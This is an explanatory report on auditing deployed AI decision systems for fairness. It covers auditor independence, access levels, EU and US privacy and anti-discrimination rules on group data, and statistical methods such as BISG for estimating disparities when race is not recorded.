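# Auditing Deployed AI Systems Under Privacy and Security Constraints

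## What an audit needs and what can be withheld

Courts, welfare offices, insurers and banks use AI systems to decide, or to help staff decide, who gets parole, benefits, insurance or a loan. Companies also offer chatbots that millions of people consult about their health, work and money. An audit examines whether such a system treats people as it should. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set beforehand. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a newer definition from a book by the Marquand House Collective: "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. Under either definition, an audit needs something to judge the system against, which may be a statute, an industry standard or the company's own advertising.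 The auditor is the party that carries out the audit, and the auditee is the organisation whose system is examined.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, count a system as deployed once it goes into at least partial working operation. Most testing happens before that, under controlled conditions. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only afterwards, because the population changes, users adapt to the system's outputs, and some users find unplanned uses. An auditor can examine what a deployed system has already done, which Cen and Alur call a retrospective audit, or how it would handle cases that have not yet come up, which they call a prospective audit. A retrospective audit needs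 records and a prospective audit needs access to the system, so an auditor who can't do one can sometimes do the other.

### Internal, contracted and independent auditors

The literature has no agreed names for different kinds of auditor, so the same accounting firm can be called internal, external or third-party, depending on the author. Cen and Alur call auditors external if the organisation hires them and third-party if it does not, as with regulators, journalists and non-profits. *AI auditing* (2024) treats every auditor with a contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" whom large online platforms must engage under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) adds that a consultant may be called a "third party" and still not count as external oversight, because the company pays for the work.

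It is simpler to classify auditors by their relationship to the auditee. An internal auditor works for the auditee. A contracted auditor is an outside body that works under an agreement with the auditee, while an independent auditor has no such agreement.

Internal audits catch faults before release and check compliance, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders do not regard them as credible. The paper presents external audits as the solution and counts commercial audit firms as external auditors. That seems too generous, since a client can write a narrow contract. A better test, from Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), is whether the developer or deployer controls which systems are reviewed, what questions the auditor may ask, and how much of the findings others can read.

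Two current arrangements show how much auditors and auditees can settle by contract. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as employee-like. A month later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment and the timing of publication. Both programmes concern the safety of the most capable models rather than fairness in lending, but they illustrate a general bargain in which the contracted auditor sees more than an outsider would, on terms that the auditee has helped to write.

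Independent auditors are not bound by those terms, but they usually see much less. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams can typically inspect the model itself, trusted outside auditors get a partial view, and academic researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users can only try inputs and see the outputs. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher observe in *Access Denied* (2025) that organisations grant data access mainly on their own terms when no statute or standard specifies what an auditor must receive.

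### Records and group labels

A subgroup is a part of the affected population, such as people of one ethnicity, age or language, or of some combination of these. To find out whether a system harms one, an auditor needs:

1. records of outcomes, meaning what the system decided about each person and, where anyone knows it, what turned out to be true;
2. group labels, meaning a record of which subgroup each person belongs to;
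3. access to the system, so as to try inputs or look inside.

The example of a lender with 10,000 applicants shows how an audit uses records and labels. Group A has 9,000 applicants, of whom 6,000 would repay a loan. The lender approves 4,800 of the 6,000 who would repay and 600 of the 3,000 who would not. Group B has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 would repay. The lender approves 420 of the 600 who would repay and 30 of the 400 who would not. These counts form a confusion matrix for each group, a table of how many correct and incorrect decisions of each kind the lender made.

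| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 4,800 | 420 |
| Would repay, refused | 1,200 | 180 |
| Would not repay, approved | 600 | 30 |
| Would not repay, refused | 2,400 | 370 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |
| True positive rate (approvals among those who would repay) | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate (approvals among those who would not) | 20% | 7.5% |

A disparity is a difference between subgroups in outcomes or in error rates. Zaccour and colleagues use two common measures of it, and in both they subtract the rate of the privileged group from that of the underprivileged one, so that zero means parity. *Statistical parity difference* is the gap in the rate of positive decisions, whatever the truth about each person:

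45% − 60% = **−15 percentage points**

*Average odds difference* is the mean of two gaps, one in false positive rates and one in true positive rates:

½ × [(7.5% − 20%) + (70% − 80%)] = ½ × (−12.5 − 10) = **−11.25 percentage points**

An approval counts as the positive decision, so the minus sign means that group B does worse. Counting refusals as positive instead would reverse the sign without changing the sizes.

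Statistical parity difference does not account for repayment, and group B contains a slightly smaller share of people who would repay (60%, against two thirds in group A). If the lender had applied group A's true and false positive rates to group B, it would have approved 480 of the 600 people who would repay and 80 of the 400 who would not, or 56% in all. So about 4 of the 15 points reflect the difference in repayment, and the other 11 reflect the lender's treatment of people who were equally likely to repay.

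Average odds difference removes the repayment effect, but its two halves can cancel. If group B's true positive rate were 10 points below group A's and its false positive rate 10 points above, the average would be zero, although the lender would be refusing a larger share of good payers in group B than in group A and approving a larger share of bad ones. A careful auditor therefore reports both gaps alongside the average. Here the clearest grievance is the gap in true positive rates, because at group A's rate, 60 more people in group B who would have repaid would have received loans.

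An audit's result can depend on the criterion it uses. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the false positive rates of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The developer replied that the tool satisfied a different standard, calibration, under which defendants with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Vadlamani and colleagues infer from the dispute that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has specified the criterion.

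Without group labels, the two matrices combine into one, in which the lender approves 58.5% of all applicants and 79% of those who would repay. Both rates are close to group A's because nine in ten applicants belong to group A, so an auditor can't detect the gap between the groups from them.

Incomplete records cause a different problem, because a real lender learns who repays only among the 5,850 people it approved. The other 4,150 never had a loan to repay, so the table's rows for refused applicants would not exist in any file. An auditor could still calculate statistical parity difference, which needs only decisions and group labels, but could calculate average odds difference only with some other evidence of who would have repaid.

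Errors in the records also distort results more when a group is small. If a clerk entered ten of group B's 30 mistaken approvals as refusals, the group's measured false positive rate would drop from 7.5% to 5%. The same error in group A would lower its rate from 20% to 19.7%. Zaccour and colleagues ran simulated audits at Oxford to measure how far degraded data can mislead an auditor.

### Access to the system

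Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrow their vocabulary from software testing and extend it:

- *Black-box access*: the auditor designs inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs. With the lender, this means submitting one application twice with a single detail changed.
- *Grey-box access*: the auditor also sees some of the inner workings, such as the probabilities behind an output. A refusal that missed the threshold by a hair now looks different from a hopeless one.
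- *White-box access*: the auditor can inspect everything in the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computations it performs on each input, and can train it further to see what changes.
- *Outside-the-box access*: the auditor receives material about how the developer built the system and how the deployer uses it, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

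Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access, not a level above white-box access. It does not by itself let an auditor run any tests, and an auditor who has all the weights still cannot tell from them which applicants the developer left out of the training data. Casper and colleagues also describe what they call de facto white-box access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

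Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. Queries definitely provide evidence about the system itself, they say, whereas a document may describe something the developer intended or has since changed. The same test also works on different kinds of model, and the auditee does not have to reveal the model's design. Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot establish a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

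Some audits have managed with less than this minimum. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to detect fraud in childcare allowances. According to Zaccour and colleagues, it had only confusion matrices for past decisions by gender, with no individual records and no way to query the model. The comparison between genders still served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. In 2023 the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net audited the family allowance fund's fraud detection algorithm without labelled data or queries. It built a replica of the model and ran profiles of invented but typical claimants through it.

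Records and access can therefore substitute for each other to some degree. An auditor who has a log of decisions does not need to query the model about those people, and an auditor who has the inputs and can query the model can regenerate the decisions. Group labels are harder to replace, because a lender's model may not contain any information about an applicant's ethnicity that an auditor could extract.

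### How each need goes missing

Privacy rules mostly deprive audits of group labels. One goal of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is data minimisation, which means an organisation should collect and share no more personal data than its purpose requires. A lender can score applicants without knowing their ethnicity, so it has a reason not to ask. Without that data, nobody can split the confusion matrix by ethnicity. Zaccour and colleagues cite other researchers' warnings that overemphasising minimisation hides inequality in this way.

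Security concerns restrict access to the system. An auditor with a copy of a model's weights can leak them or have them stolen, and detailed knowledge of a system's safeguards helps people bypass them. Anthropic says it doesn't publish all its safety information partly because some of it could help malicious actors. These concerns are greatest for white-box access and much weaker for black-box queries to a system that the public can already query.

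Companies can withhold records of outcomes as well as documents on grounds of commercial confidentiality. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that AI companies have become more restrictive about their data and model designs to protect their competitive advantage. A lender's decision log is sensitive for the same reason, since a rival with enough scored applications could imitate the model. Confidentiality can also limit what auditors publish about evidence they have seen. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it said the evidence could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, so readers know it is missing but cannot check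 the reasoning that relies on it.

Any of these refusals may reflect a legal bar or the auditee's own choice. A refusal is a choice if the auditee could lawfully hand over the material. Rao and colleagues quote a passage on activity logs that includes both kinds of obstacle. A company may not legally share personal data in the logs without consent, and its privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. The company made those commitments itself and could word the next contract differently. Some statutes allow businesses to withhold information but don't require them to. Cen and Alur point out that California's privacy act requires risk assessments from certain businesses but does not oblige them to divulge trade secrets in them, which leaves the decision with the business. Voluntary access is entirely the auditee's choice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised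 outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Outside pressure can overturn a choice to withhold data. ProPublica obtained its COMPAS data through a public records request, and the researchers who audited a risk tool used by the US immigration authorities obtained theirs through court orders. If the law forbids disclosure, however, an auditor needs the consent of the people concerned, a change in the law, or a method that produces the result without disclosing the data.

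Until one of those arrives, auditors work with substitutes, each of which has a requirement of its own.

| Missing need | Substitute | What the auditor still has to have |
|---|---|---|
| Records of outcomes | Reduced, noisy or artificial versions of the records | An auditee willing to prepare them |
| Records of outcomes | Automated summaries of private conversations | An auditee willing to run the summarising program |
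| Records of outcomes | Reports from users | Users who notice a harm and report it |
| Group labels | Proxies, such as surname and address, from which to estimate the label | Outcome records that include the proxy |
| Group labels | Computation on labels that stay hidden from the auditor | Someone who holds the labels and agrees to the computation |
| Access to the model's inner workings | Constructed test cases | Permission, or a public channel, to send queries |
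| Access to the model's inner workings | Computation on a model that stays hidden from the auditor | The auditee's cooperation |

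## How privacy law leaves auditors without group labels

An auditor who asks a lender for its confusion matrix by ethnicity will often be told that the lender doesn't know anyone's ethnicity, and this is usually true. Many organisations have never recorded the ethnicity, religion or disability of the people they make decisions about, because the law either forbids them to ask or allows it only under conditions their lawyers are reluctant to test. The EU and the United States restrict this collection in different ways, and both changed their rules in the same week of July 2026.

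### The GDPR's general ban

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing special category data, including collecting or storing it, unless one of ten exceptions applies. This category covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, health (including disability), and sex life or sexual orientation. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma. EU law forbids discrimination on these grounds, and organisations are supposed to audit their AI systems for it, but the law also generally forbids them from collecting the data.

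Gender and age are not among the GDPR's special categories of personal data, which can be processed only under one of ten exceptions. The Dutch tax administration could therefore count its fraud decisions by gender without an exception, but it would have needed one to count them by ethnicity.

In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) examined which exception an organisation could use to check a hiring system already in operation. Their team was made up of computer scientists, lawyers and staff of the job site InfoJobs. Under the rules before the 2026 change, they found only one candidate, the explicit consent of the person concerned. Consent counts only if the person has a genuine choice, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body responsible for the consistent application of the GDPR, considers that unlikely where one side holds power over the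 other. A job applicant, for example, may fear being rejected for refusing. He and colleagues conclude that an employer generally cannot rely on consent. A lender that asks its loan applicants for consent would face much the same objection.

One way to obtain group labels is for an independent third party to ask job candidates for consent after they have received their results. The data is used only for fairness monitoring, and the employer takes no part in collecting it.

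### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, created a further exception. Its Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act classes uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. A provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops a system, and a deployer is one that uses it.

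The exception was narrow. *It's complicated* (2025) points out that it applied only to high-risk systems. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) had already noted that, under the draft, only providers could use it, so a bank that bought its scoring software could not. According to He and colleagues, it also covered only development, because it referred to the quality of the datasets that providers use for training, validation and testing. The Act required providers to monitor high-risk systems after release but gave them no clear legal basis for using the data needed to monitor for bias.

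*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Its first paragraph keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems. The second extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The preamble explains that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias can do damage in systems outside the high-risk class too, such as tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

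Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- (b) The organisation applies technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- (c) It controls and documents access strictly, so that only authorised people bound to confidentiality can see the data.
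- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to it in any other way.
- (e) It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its processing records state why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have sufficed.

A lender that deletes its group labels under condition (e) after fixing a disparity in a long-running system will have to collect labels again to find out whether the fix has lasted.

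The Commission's proposal of November 2025 was looser, requiring only that processing be "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) and asked for strict necessity throughout. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that negotiators reinstated that standard on 7 May 2026, and both paragraphs of the final article use the words "strictly necessary".

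Article 4a may leave one gap in place. Its paragraph 1 still refers to the same dataset duties as the old exception. Under the reasoning of He and colleagues, who wrote before the change, a high-risk provider would therefore still be unable to use paragraph 1 for a system in operation. Paragraph 2 contains no such reference, so Article 4a, read literally, leaves a bank freer to test the credit model it uses than the vendor that built the model.

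### Who can rely on Article 4a

Article 4a helps providers and deployers but does not directly help independent auditors. It does not list them among those who may process the data, and condition (d) bars providers and deployers from passing on group labels they collect under the article. A university or non-profit needs another exception in the GDPR, such as consent from people who volunteer their data, or the scientific research exception where EU or national law supports it. Separate EU rules let researchers request data from very large online platforms, but a platform cannot provide ethnicity data it never recorded.

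It is less clear whether a lender may share group labels with an auditor it hires. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes a firm that processes data on an organisation's behalf, which suggests that an auditor working under the lender's instructions might be allowed to see the labels. However, Article 4a uses the phrase "other parties" and does not refer to that definition. A cautious lender would run the calculation itself and give the auditor only the resulting matrices, so the auditor would have to rely on the lender's labels and arithmetic.

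Public bodies can get somewhat more information. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, a national equality body can demand information that organisations keep under the Act. It makes the request through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could get a bias report this way if someone had written one. However, Article 4a(2) states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so a deployer can choose not to check. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but lawmakers have postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for those embedded in products.

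### The United States

American restrictions depend on the sector. In consumer lending, the main one is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The reasoning is that lenders can't discriminate using information they don't have. The major exception is home loans, where federal rules require lenders to ask so that regulators can look for discrimination. For a car loan or credit card, the lender normally has no record of the applicant's race, so analysts estimate it from surname and address.

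Regulation B lets a lender ask applicants about protected characteristics to test its own compliance. If the lender then corrects any likely violation, the regulation generally shields the results from regulators and applicants. As under Article 4a, only the organization being audited may find out whether its decisions discriminate.

Small-business lending is due to become another exception. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to collect data on applications from women-owned and minority-owned firms. In 2026 the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, revised its rule implementing the section, changing which lenders and data points it covers and setting the compliance date at 1 January 2028.

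The Privacy Act of 1974 lets a federal agency keep information about a person only if it is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or executive order. The agency may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including religion, unless a statute or the person authorises it or the record falls within authorised law enforcement. It also needs the person's written consent to disclose a record, unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. A benefits office that wants to check an algorithm for racial disparities must therefore show that race is necessary to its mandate before recording it. The disclosure rule also limits what the office can share with an outside auditor, though one exception lets agencies release records for statistical research in a form that does not identify anyone.

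How much these limits matter depends on whether anyone has a legal reason to measure. For decades that reason was disparate impact, which the consumer advocates at NCLC describe as liability for practices that are neutral on their face but adversely affect people in a protected class. This liability doesn't require proof of intent, so the evidence is largely statistical and requires group labels. In April 2025 a presidential executive order told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective 21 July, removed it from the rules for credit.

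The CFPB's final rule takes the position that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims, which Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes as a first for the bureau in the statute's nearly 50 years. The bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule changes only the bureau's interpretation of the statute, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts will agree. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment discrimination statute in 1991, so no agency can remove it there.

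The new rule keeps the ban on asking about race and closes one of the few exceptions. Lenders could ask when they ran a special purpose credit programme, which serves a disadvantaged group, but NCLC says for-profit lenders can now hardly offer these programmes. American lenders therefore still lack group labels, and they have less reason than before to want them.

### What practitioners said in 2020

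Statutes explain only part of the shortage of group labels. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on detecting bias or knew the rules on demographic data. In interviews of 60 to 75 minutes, they asked for examples of successful and failed attempts to use the data. All but four interviewees worked for for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States. The study predates the AI Act. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and looked for people already involved in fairness work, so the sample probably makes the industry look better than it is.

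Almost every participant said that getting access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Nearly all companies that collected their own data had gender and age, and they often used both to look for bias. Few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and the occasional financial service had data on race, and most did not try to test for racial bias at all. One product manager at a social media company said that people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team presented an assessment.

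Few participants thought that the GDPR prohibited collection outright. Their companies mostly avoided special category data because that was safer, and the GDPR influenced legal teams even in the United States. Data minimisation was also an obstacle to requests for new data. Fairness tests are experimental and their benefit is hard to prove beforehand, so requests often stalled when someone asked whether the team really needed the data.

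Companies also disapproved of estimating missing group labels, in part because privacy laws give people a right to see their data and it was unclear whether this right covers a guess about their race. External consultants and firms that sell software to other businesses had the least access to group labels. Some outside auditors received pseudonymised records, but many received no demographic data.

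The interviews suggest that a wider legal permission such as Article 4a will not produce many group labels by itself. A legal team that was more cautious than the old rules required has little reason to make full use of the new permission, particularly when it comes with six conditions and no duty to use it.

### The dispute over collecting the data

The argument for collection is that people cannot correct a disparity they cannot see, and the lender's disparity is hidden once its two matrices are combined. The privacy regulators, the EDPB and EDPS, accept this argument. In their joint opinion, they acknowledge that processing sensitive data to find bias creates additional risks for the people in the dataset, but that undetected bias may present a wider risk to everyone whose data the system later processes, and even to society as a whole. They therefore supported the extension in principle.

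To prevent abuse, however, the regulators asked lawmakers to limit the permission outside the high-risk class to cases where the possible harm from bias is "sufficiently serious". The final text omits that phrase, but it does limit the permission to bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, as the regulators had also asked. That scope is still broad, since a great many decisions about people involve a fundamental right.

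The oldest objection to recording group labels is that they could be misused, since a lender that records ethnicity to check its decisions could also use it to make them. Another is that people could be re-identified, because removing names does not hide someone who is the only applicant of a given ethnicity and age in a small town. Article 4a's controls on access and re-use address both risks as far as an organisation follows them, but condition (d) denies access to the data to people who might check whether it does.

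Mistrust is harder to remove by law, and it distorts the measurement. He and colleagues warn that when applicants are reluctant to share sensitive data, the monitor is left with sparse and biased samples. Suppose the lender asks for ethnicity after its decisions, when consent is most credible. In group B, 60% of the 450 approved applicants answer, but only 30% of the 550 refused ones do. The lender then counts 270 approvals among 435 answers, an approval rate of 62%. If group A's applicants answer at the same rate whatever the decision, their measured approval rate stays at 60%. Group B then appears to lead by about 2 points, although its true approval rate is 15 points lower. Asking before the decision might make response rates more even, but applicants would then be under the pressure that makes consent doubtful.

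Some critics question whether fairness research should rely on standard classes of race, gender and disability at all. Andrus and colleagues cite this work and do not recommend simply lowering the barriers to collecting such data. Crude classes can also hide the harm auditors are looking for. If group B consisted of two communities of 500 people each, with approval rates of 60% and 30%, an auditor using a form with one box for both would see only the combined rate of 45%. The first community would have no gap with group A, while the second would have a gap of 30 points. A form with two boxes would reveal this difference, but members of the smaller groups would be easier to identify.

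## Estimating disparities when group membership is not recorded

A lender that has never asked about ethnicity still has its applicants' surnames and addresses, which are both correlated with ethnicity. An auditor can use census tables of these correlations to calculate how likely each applicant is to belong to a group, and then estimate a disparity from those probabilities. American regulators, health researchers and tax economists have all used this method. Auditors can also avoid guessing about individuals, either by asking a statistics office for totals on whole groups or by searching the outcome records for clusters of people whom a system treats unusually badly.

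### From surname and address to a probability

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) presents it as a formal combination of two older practices, guessing from the surname alone and guessing from the address alone. For each person, the analyst does the following:

1. Look up the surname in a census list, which gives the share of its bearers in each group.
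2. Look up the area, and calculate what share of each group's whole population lives there.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

In symbols:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose there are only two groups, and people with an applicant's surname are split evenly between them. The applicant's area is home to 0.04% of the first group and 0.01% of the second. Multiplying each percentage by the surname probability of 0.5 gives 0.02% for the first group and 0.005% for the second. The probability that the applicant belongs to the first group is therefore 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005), or 80%.

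The area figure is the share of a group's national members who live in the area, though it is easy to misread as the group's share of the area's residents. If the first group has 10 million members nationally and the second has 200 million, this area contains 4,000 people from the first and 20,000 from the second. Most residents belong to the second group, but the applicant probably belongs to the first, because a surname split evenly between the two groups is already strong evidence for the much smaller one.

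Multiplying the two figures is correct only if surname and area are independent within each group. That fails if, for example, Chinese and Filipino families live in different suburbs and the census table counts both as Asian. Rare surnames are also a problem, because a surname missing from the census list gets a generic starting probability and the estimate then depends almost entirely on the address. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) explains this problem and proposes a model that learns from the listed surnames to predict the groups of unlisted ones. BIFSG, a common extension of BISG, also multiplies by a term for the first name.

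The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million in 2013. Republican staff on a House committee called the method "junk science". Researchers who tested race proxies on mortgage applications, where lenders do record race, found that the estimated disparities were larger than the true ones.

### Two ways to calculate the disparity

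Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out why. An analyst who has the probabilities can assign each person to the likeliest group and then compare approval rates as if the labels were real. Analysts often set a threshold, such as 80%, and drop everyone whose probabilities all fall below it. The alternative is to weight. An applicant with an 80% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.8 of a person in group A and 0.2 of a person in group B, and the estimated approval rate for group A is

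(sum of probability × decision) / (sum of probabilities)

where the decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a town that has two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The analyst knows only each applicant's address, so assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood a 70% probability of belonging to group A. The first two lending policies below are theirs, and the third swaps the two groups' approval rates in the second. The gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's.

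| Lending policy | True gap | Estimate by likeliest group | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the richer neighbourhood, 20% of A and 30% of B in the poorer one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approves 80% of A and 70% of B in the richer neighbourhood, 30% of A and 20% of B in the poorer one | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

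Assigning people to their most likely group exaggerates the gap in all three rows. The 30 members of group B in the richer neighbourhood have the best chance of a loan in their group, but this method counts them as group A. It also counts the 30 members of group A in the poorer neighbourhood as group B. The classification errors are related to the outcome because address predicts both ethnicity and income.

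The weighted estimate is exactly right in the first row, too high in the second and too low in the third. Chen and colleagues prove that its error depends on a single quantity, the covariance between group membership and outcome among people with the same proxies. With a very large sample, the error in group A's estimated rate is

− (average covariance between belonging to A and being approved, within each neighbourhood) / (share of A in the population)

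In the third row, group A's members do 10 points better than their neighbours from group B. The covariance in each neighbourhood is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021, and group A is half of the population, so its estimated rate is 4.2 points too low. Group B's is 4.2 points too high. These errors shrink the gap from 30 points to 21.6.

The weighted estimate is therefore unbiased if people with the same surname and address get the same treatment on average, whatever their ethnicity. If a lender treats them differently because of their ethnicity, the estimate misses part of the discrimination. The condition holds if the decision depends only on recorded inputs and the proxies include all of them, but a credit model uses many inputs that no census table breaks down by ethnicity.

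Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public file has no surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Assigning applicants to their most likely group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and raising the probability threshold for assignment increased the error. The share of applicants left unclassified also rose, from 6.5% at a threshold of 50% to 63% at 90%. A lower threshold gave a smaller error only because two opposite biases partly cancelled out, and an auditor could not count on that happening in other data.

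The weighted method understated the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants did better than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, the likeliest-group method could overstate or understate the gap, and the weighted method understated it only slightly. An auditor who has good reason to think that a minority does worse than its neighbours can treat the weighted estimate as a minimum, but otherwise the direction of the error is unknown.

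### Why some researchers report only a range

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor who has one file with decisions and proxies and another with proxies and group labels, but no file that links decisions to labels. Many different disparities are consistent with both files, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow them down. They therefore argue that the auditor should not report a single estimate of the disparity.

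An area with 100 applicants shows why. If the lender approved 60 of them and 20 belong to group B, anywhere from none to all of those 20 may be among the approved. Group B's approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If 90 of the 100 belong to group B, at least 50 of them must have got loans, because there are only 10 other people to fill the 60 approvals. At most 60 did, so group B's rate lies between 56% and 67%. In general, if *p* is the group's share of the area and *r* is the approval rate there, the share of applicants who both belong to the group and got a loan lies between

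max(0, *p* + *r* − 1) and min(*p*, *r*)

Kallus and colleagues add up these limits over all areas to get the lowest and highest disparities consistent with the data. The range narrows to a single value if the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcome, or if the auditor assumes that group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxies. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic in most cases.

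They tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications from people earning up to $100,000, with county, income or both as proxies. Every range contained the true disparity, but all the ranges were wide and included zero. Counties are a much cruder proxy than surnames combined with census tracts, so BISG would presumably have given narrower ranges. In a second case, about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to give narrow ranges. Few auditors will have genetic data, and lenders should not have it.

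### The study of American tax audits

The most thorough use of these methods is a study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race and selects many returns for audit automatically. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often the IRS audits Black taxpayers compared with everyone else. The study was led from Stanford, included economists from the IRS and the Treasury on its team, and appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

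They used about 148 million returns for the tax year 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. They also had 71,878 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had assigned at random for research. They needed the random audits because the IRS learns about underreported tax only on the returns it examines, much as a lender learns about repayment only from the people it approves.

The researchers estimated race from first name, surname and census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. All three were available for 73% of returns, and the researchers used whichever they had for the rest. The average estimated probability of being Black was 12.2%, matching the census figure for the Black share of the population. The probability was 10% or lower for 77% of taxpayers and 90% or higher for 4.4%.

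The range that Kallus and colleagues recommend was too wide to show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. Elzayn and colleagues obtained a narrower range by adding two assumptions. Their lower estimate is the weighted one. For the upper estimate, they fitted a straight line to the tax audit rates at each probability of being Black and took the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

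The two estimates err for different reasons. The weighted one is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The straight line is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. This could happen because distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods go along with lower incomes. If both of these things are true, the real disparity lies between the two estimates:

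weighted estimate ≤ true disparity ≤ straight-line estimate

The team could test both conditions in North Carolina, where voter registration records include self-reported race. Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million of these records to tax returns. The conditions held for taxpayers overall and for those who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for working people on low and middle incomes. Records from six other states gave similar results.

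The weighted estimate is that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate of the difference is 1.34 points. Based on these two estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Estimating race from location alone gave similar results, as did using returns from 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

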